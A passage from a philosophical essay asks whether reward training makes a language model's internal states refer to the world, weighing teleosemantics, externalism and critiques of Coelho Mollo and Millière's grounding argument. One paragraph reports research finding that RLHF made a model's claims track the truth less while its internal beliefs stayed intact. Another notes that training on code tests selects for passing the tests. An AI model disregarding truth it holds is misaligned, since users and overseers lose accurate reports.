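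Evidence about training should matter, because the 2020 argument was about systems that learn from text alone. Many current chatbots also train on images, and RLVR gives them the results of running code. segyges complains that people still use the argument against models that meet its authors' own criteria for a connection to the world. That complaint is fair with respect to the original argument. To maintain that no chatbot has a mind behind its text, Bender needs a reason that also covers systems trained on images and on rewards from running code.

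Evidence from inside the network could also bear on the question. Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to rename such a part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. A system could pass this test, though it is demanding.

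For communicative intent, G0034 might be an internal state that encodes what a reply is meant to achieve. It should form before the words and stay the same when the wording changes. Changing it from "help find the phone" to "admire the phone" should change the reply to match. Researchers could look for it in copies of a model saved before and after reward training. If it controlled the replies only in the later copy, that would be the best evidence so far that rewards can supply something like an intention.

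Bender might reply that this would still be a pattern in a system that manipulates form. It would then be reasonable to ask what people have in addition. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, raises this objection to interviews in which Bender and other experts distinguish human from machine intelligence. Bender answers there that people attach meaning to words, and Downes complains that nobody explains how. The 2020 paper partly explains this by requiring a connection between what a speaker intends and something outside language. On that view, researchers who found G0034 would still have to show that it was about a phone.

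## The argument that reward training makes internal states refer to the world

Suppose researchers found an internal state that steered a chatbot's replies about a lost phone. The state might be about phones, or it might only reflect how the word "phone" is used with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, because a network computes with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of the symbols older AI programs used. They argue that some of a chatbot's internal states refer to things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. Reward training is their clearest example of how a state could come to do so.

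### The argument in five steps

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution or learning selected it for carrying that information.
2. The world shapes what people write, so a network trained on their text has internal states that carry information about the world.
3. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy selects some of these states, because the information they carry helps the model give true answers.
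4. So some internal states of a model fine-tuned in this way refer to things in the world.
5. Those states help to produce the model's words, so some of its words also have a meaning that doesn't depend on a reader.

"Information" here means a correlation that exists because one thing causes another, as fire causes smoke. A language model is linked to fire indirectly, through people who saw fires and wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people depend on indirect links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

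Carrying information about something isn't enough to refer to it, because every effect carries information about its cause. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), a critique of the argument, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without meaning anything. For a state to represent something, the system also has to use the information, and the state has to be capable of being wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, but they can also respond to the sides of an illusory triangle. To call that a mistake, we need a standard for what the neurons are supposed to do, which the history of selection is meant to provide.

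### Monkeys, frogs and the theory of content

The first step relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories meant to explain how mental states can be about things, usually in purely physical terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. These theories start from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function.

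The chapter *Teleosemantics* applies this to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third, which are sensible responses to a leopard, an eagle and a snake respectively. The first call means that a leopard is nearby, because that is when running into a tree helps a monkey survive. If a monkey gives that call when no leopard is nearby, the call is false.

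Philosophers disagree about which part of the history matters most. Ruth Millikan, who developed much of the theory, focuses on the consumer of a signal (here, the monkey that hears the call) and what must be true for its response to succeed. Karen Neander focuses more on what the mechanism producing the signal was selected to respond to. Nicholas Shea allows learning within a single lifetime to play the role of natural selection, so the theory can apply to a trained network.

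An old puzzle about frogs illustrates the disagreement. A frog shoots out its tongue when cells in its visual system respond to a passing fly, but it will also strike at a small pellet. Where frogs evolved, nearly all small, dark, moving things were flies. The cells misrepresent the pellet if they represent flies, but not if they represent small, dark, moving things. Millikan's approach favours flies, or more exactly frog food, because only food makes the strike worthwhile. Neander's favours small, dark, moving things, because those are what the cells can detect.

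### How the argument changed between 2023 and 2026

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière based most of the argument on RLHF. Pretraining only compares a model's predictions with text, so it seemed to offer no standard that depended on the world. In RLHF, raters who preferred true answers supplied one. They also suggested, more tentatively, that a prompt asking for truthful answers might temporarily set such a standard, and that pretraining might be enough for a model trained on the moves of a game.

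A 2025 revision added a separate argument about pretraining. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. If 50 situations can each be described in the same 200 ways, a network could memorise 10,000 sentences or keep track of 50 situations and 200 ways of wording them. The second option takes much less space, so training should favour states that track the situation. The revision's main evidence is Othello-GPT, the network that learned to represent the board from lists of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a board game, with its fixed pieces and exact rules, is much tidier than ordinary text.

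The abstract of the version published in February 2026 names Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, information and selection, and doesn't single out fine-tuning. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward and say that predicting text may sometimes be enough for reference. They used to treat reward training as the main source of reference, and now treat it as the most obvious of several. For subjects where pretraining already provides reference, a base model's states would refer before any reward training.

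In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since fine-tuning isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having internal states that refer to things, since many simple animals have such states and a system could in principle produce impressive text without them.

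They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment. One network goes through pretraining and preference training. Another goes through only pretraining but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights. The two networks would respond identically to every prompt. Yet any state that refers to something because of preference training would do so only in the first network, since the second never had that training.

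This makes reference very different from the abilities that most experiments on chatbots measure. A probe or a causal intervention can show that a state carries information and that the network uses it, but it would give the same result in both networks, so researchers would also have to study the training. It also follows that reward training could make a state refer to something without making the model any better at anything.

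Neurons that represent edges don't understand edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a language model understands its words or has any conception of truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that current models represent the world in the way teleosemantics requires, but argues that a system could understand things without representing the world that way. On either view, showing that a chatbot's states refer to the world would not settle whether it understands a conversation.

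### A state that marks a user as a beginner

Chatbots form internal estimates of their users' education, and changing those estimates changes the replies. Suppose a similar state distinguishes beginners at programming from experts and makes the chatbot explain things more simply to beginners. The state easily meets the first condition, because beginners tend to ask different questions and use different words, so a state that responds to their messages carries information about what they know.

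Whether training selected the state for carrying that information depends on who gives the reward. Suppose 100 messages all sound as if a beginner wrote them, but beginners wrote only 90 and experts in a hurry wrote the other 10. The state responds to all 100, and the chatbot gives a simple explanation each time.

A contractor who sees only the messages will probably prefer the simple explanation in all 100 cases. The state is wrong about ten of the users, but these errors don't lower the reward, so training doesn't correct them. If the users gave the ratings, the ten experts might rate the simple explanation poorly, and training would then favour any cue that distinguished them. But some beginners think they are experts and might reject an explanation they need. Their ratings would train the model to track how users see themselves. A reward based on whether users could afterwards fix their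 own programs would depend more on what they know.

The user's lack of knowledge is like the fly, and a message that sounds like a beginner's is like the small dark thing. A defender of the argument could say that the contractor's ratings still depend on real beginners, because a contractor only associates certain questions with inexperience if beginners tend to ask them. That is true, but a frog that catches a pellet gets no food, whereas a chatbot that mistakes an expert for a beginner still gets its reward. When contractors are the judges, it seems more accurate to say that the state represents a kind of message than the user's knowledge.

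The state, like other estimates of users, may also have formed in pretraining, before the reward training. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière count a state as selected if it persists through fine-tuning because of the information it carries. But a state can also persist because nothing changed it, and RLHF's penalty for moving away from the earlier model tends to preserve states whether or not they are useful.

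Researchers could help distinguish these cases by training two copies of the same model, one on real preferences and the other on preferences shuffled so that they no longer depend on the user's expertise. If the state came to influence replies more in the first copy than in the second, the information it carried would be part of the reason for its influence in the first.

Even then, "beginner" might be only a rough translation of what the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's states may have partly alien contents, because its training is so unlike a human life. The state might track some feature of messages that matters for reward but that no human concept quite matches.

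### Do rewards track approval or truth?

The same doubt applies to the third step of the argument as a whole. Raters reward answers they believe are true, even when those beliefs are wrong. When the beliefs are right, either the truth of the answers or the raters' approval could explain why training kept a state. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. Ruyant's related proposal, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, is that a model represents a class of appropriate replies that its makers have constructed.

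In their main example, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained by DPO on rankings from judges who consider only how much truth and falsehood each reply contains. They add that the model's states can refer even if the model is inaccurate, since a state can have the function of tracking something and still fail to track it. But real raters also reward other things, such as agreement with the user, and the example avoids this difficulty by assumption.

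*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a better reply. In pretraining, a false sentence counts against a model only if it was an improbable continuation of the text, whereas in RLHF a rater can reject a sentence because it is false. The falsehood then helps explain how the model changed, even though it affects the model only through a person's judgment. This argument works well when the rater looks up a date and marks an answer down for getting it wrong, but not when the rater guesses or likes the answer's tone.

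Some evidence suggests that a model can keep track of the truth while learning to disregard it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims matched the facts it had been shown, on a scale from 0 to 1. The association fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after it. The model's internal beliefs, which the researchers estimated with multiple-choice questions, did not deteriorate in the same way. So the model retained the information through training that made it less likely to report it. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, because rewards for true answers are unlikely to explain why those internal states persisted.

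Part of the objection does not apply to rewards that come from running a model's code, but training then selects for whatever the checking program tests. If a model is rewarded for passing two easy tests, training selects internal states that help it pass those tests, which may not be the same as states that help it write working code.

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside worries about exactly which content a state has. They treat theories of content as scientific explanations and think philosophers have given such worries too much weight. This is reasonable for the frog, since a biologist can explain how it feeds without deciding whether its internal state represents flies or small dark things. It is harder to defend for chatbots, because the choice between truth and approval affects what a developer should expect. A state that tracks whether a medicine is safe will serve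 a patient better than one that tracks whether a rater would think it safe, because the two will differ on exactly the questions where raters are ignorant.

The objection doesn't rule out reference, though, because raters and their beliefs are part of the world too. If approval determines the content of a chatbot's states, those states may still refer to something outside language, namely what people will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière's general conclusion could still be right, but the contents would be much less useful to someone who wants to know about uranium.

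### Selection in a single network

Evolution works on populations. Animals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the traits that helped them become common. Training usually adjusts one network, which has no rivals and leaves no offspring. It does this by gradient descent, which changes each weight a little at a time:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope measures how much the error would rise if the weight were slightly larger, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. For example, a weight might control how strongly the beginner state simplifies a reply. If making it larger would reduce the error, the slope is negative and the weight goes up. A network with the larger weight never competes with one that has the smaller weight.

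*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that gradient descent is a form of selection because it builds up improvements over many small steps. Unlike the variation in natural selection, these steps are not random, since the gradient sets their direction. The paper compares this to selective breeding, where people control the variation among the offspring.

The comparison with breeding doesn't fully answer the point about copies, because a breeder still has many animals. A more direct reply is that teleosemantics requires a state to exist because of its effects, and gradient descent meets this condition. The weight is large because larger values reduced the error. Reinforcement learning is also closer to ordinary selection than pretraining is, since the model writes varied replies and training makes the better ones more likely. Replies compete instead of networks, much as an animal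 learning by trial and error keeps the actions that worked. Even Cojocariu accepts that training involves genuine selection, and disputes only what it selects for.

### Would a cruise control refer to speed?

A car's cruise control measures the gap between the actual speed and the chosen one, and adjusts the throttle to reduce it. Engineers often do such jobs with a PID controller, a simple device that reacts to the present gap, its past total and how fast it is changing. In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers choose the internal states of any PID controller because they guide successful behaviour. If that is enough to make a chatbot's internal states refer to the world, a cruise control's states should refer to it too.

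Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree. They already hold that single groups of neurons can represent edges, so on their view reference doesn't require much sophistication. Another commenter's example, a thermometer, is easier to exclude because its reading correlates with the temperature but the thermometer doesn't use that reading. A cruise control does use its measurement of speed, and the measurement can be wrong.

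They could also resist by applying a standard from their post, that a good theory of content should explain errors and help predict what happens when a state is changed. An engineer can do both for a cruise control with one equation, and gains little by saying that a number in it refers to speed. But a chatbot's state may respond to many different phrasings and affect many different replies, so saying what it represents can summarise a great deal.

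The second reply seems better, but it makes reference depend partly on how useful the description is, which is strange because reference was supposed to hold without interpreters. The first reply avoids that problem but makes reference easy to achieve. If even a cruise control's states refer to speed, we learn very little about how a chatbot compares with a person from the fact that its states refer to phones.

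### Does reference need something at stake?

Cojocariu's critique starts from the fact that a frog that keeps striking at shadows goes hungry. The frog's own survival depends on catching the flies that its internal states represent. In a chatbot's training, by contrast, it is the raters who are in contact with the world. They judge the chatbot's text by what they know, and only a number reaches the network. On this view, the model's connection to the world is derived from theirs.

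Cojocariu argues that a living thing is connected to its surroundings before it has any words. A child knows cats from seeing, hearing and stroking them, and then learns to connect the word "cat" with that experience. A language model starts with words, and according to Cojocariu, neither later training on text nor simply adding a camera could provide the missing experience.

Cojocariu also imagines people settling on Mars with a chatbot trained on Earth. Within days, the settlers' language begins to change with their lives, and "outside" comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum. The chatbot still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. It will keep doing so until enough of the settlers' text has entered its training data, because its states track text about a world rather than the world itself. Cojocariu compares the chatbot to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

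The map is a surprising choice, because a map of Earth is still a map of Earth wherever someone takes it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a map of Paris arguably refers to Paris. A relative on Earth who had never heard of the settlement might give the same bad advice, but nobody would conclude that the relative's word "outside" referred to nothing. The example does show that the chatbot's knowledge can be out of date and that it can't notice this on its own. But if a settler mentioned Mars in the prompt, a current chatbot would probably take this into account.

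Cojocariu argues more precisely that the frog's cells respond while the fly is there and stop when it has gone, but no fire ever controlled a model's state in this way. That is true of pretraining. In use, though, someone may type "my kitchen is on fire" because it is, and the network's activations change as a result. This link to a present fire is weaker than the frog's link to the fly because it depends on the user's testimony.

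Newer systems weaken this part of the critique further. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training combines images, movements and success at a task, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Some of these systems' states persist because they helped a robot act successfully on real objects. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that attaching a finished language model to a robot that someone else's program controls adds nothing to what the model's states refer to.

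Cojocariu's remaining claim is that grounding belongs to organisms with needs and concerns, and none of these replies shows that a chatbot or a robot has either. The claim draws on Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" things (quoted in Mann 2021). If they are right, even the frog doesn't represent flies. That would undermine teleosemantics in its standard example, and the argument about chatbots would fail because of a general problem with the theory.

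Making concern essential to grounding also has a drawback. Cojocariu holds that no evaluation carried out in language could distinguish a grounded system from one with a sufficiently powerful command of words. If so, no change in how developers reward a chatbot for its text could count as evidence for or against grounding, and the verdict would follow from Cojocariu's definition of the term.

### Reference through the history of words

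Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 for a route to reference that doesn't need reward training. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1970s. Someone can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because other people passed the name down from those who knew him.

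Putnam's best-known example concerns a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. When English speakers say "water", they refer to H2O and not to XYZ, even if they couldn't tell the two apart. According to Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this to the word's natural history, in which H2O played a part and XYZ didn't. A language model learned the word from English speakers, so its "water" may share that history and refer to H2O as well.

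If this is right, rewards don't affect whether a model's words refer, since a base model got its words from the same people. The argument also avoids the puzzle about approval and truth, because a word can keep its reference even if every rater is wrong about the thing it refers to.

But the appeal to inherited history is an argument about words, and it is much weaker as an argument about what goes on inside the network. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that an inherited history explains how a model's words may connect to earlier human uses, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the network's vectors come to be about anything. A photocopy of a letter about water is also about water, because its meaning comes from the person who wrote the letter. The comparison isn't exact, since a chatbot writes new sentences, but the history of the word "water" can't establish that any state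 of the network represents water.

Ostertag denies that the history is enough to explain reference, even for words. The objection draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case instead of another. The fact that a key was cut for the front door can explain why it opens that door and not the back one, but not how locks work or why a piece of metal can open anything. Similarly, the presence of H2O in English speakers' surroundings could explain why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, without explaining why the sound refers to anything at all.

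Ostertag criticizes a bare history of this kind, and externalists may be able to add the speaker's intention to it. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. If a model's words need such an intention behind them, Mandelkern and Linzen's argument faces the same doubts about intention as the octopus did, and it would again matter whether reward training can supply one.
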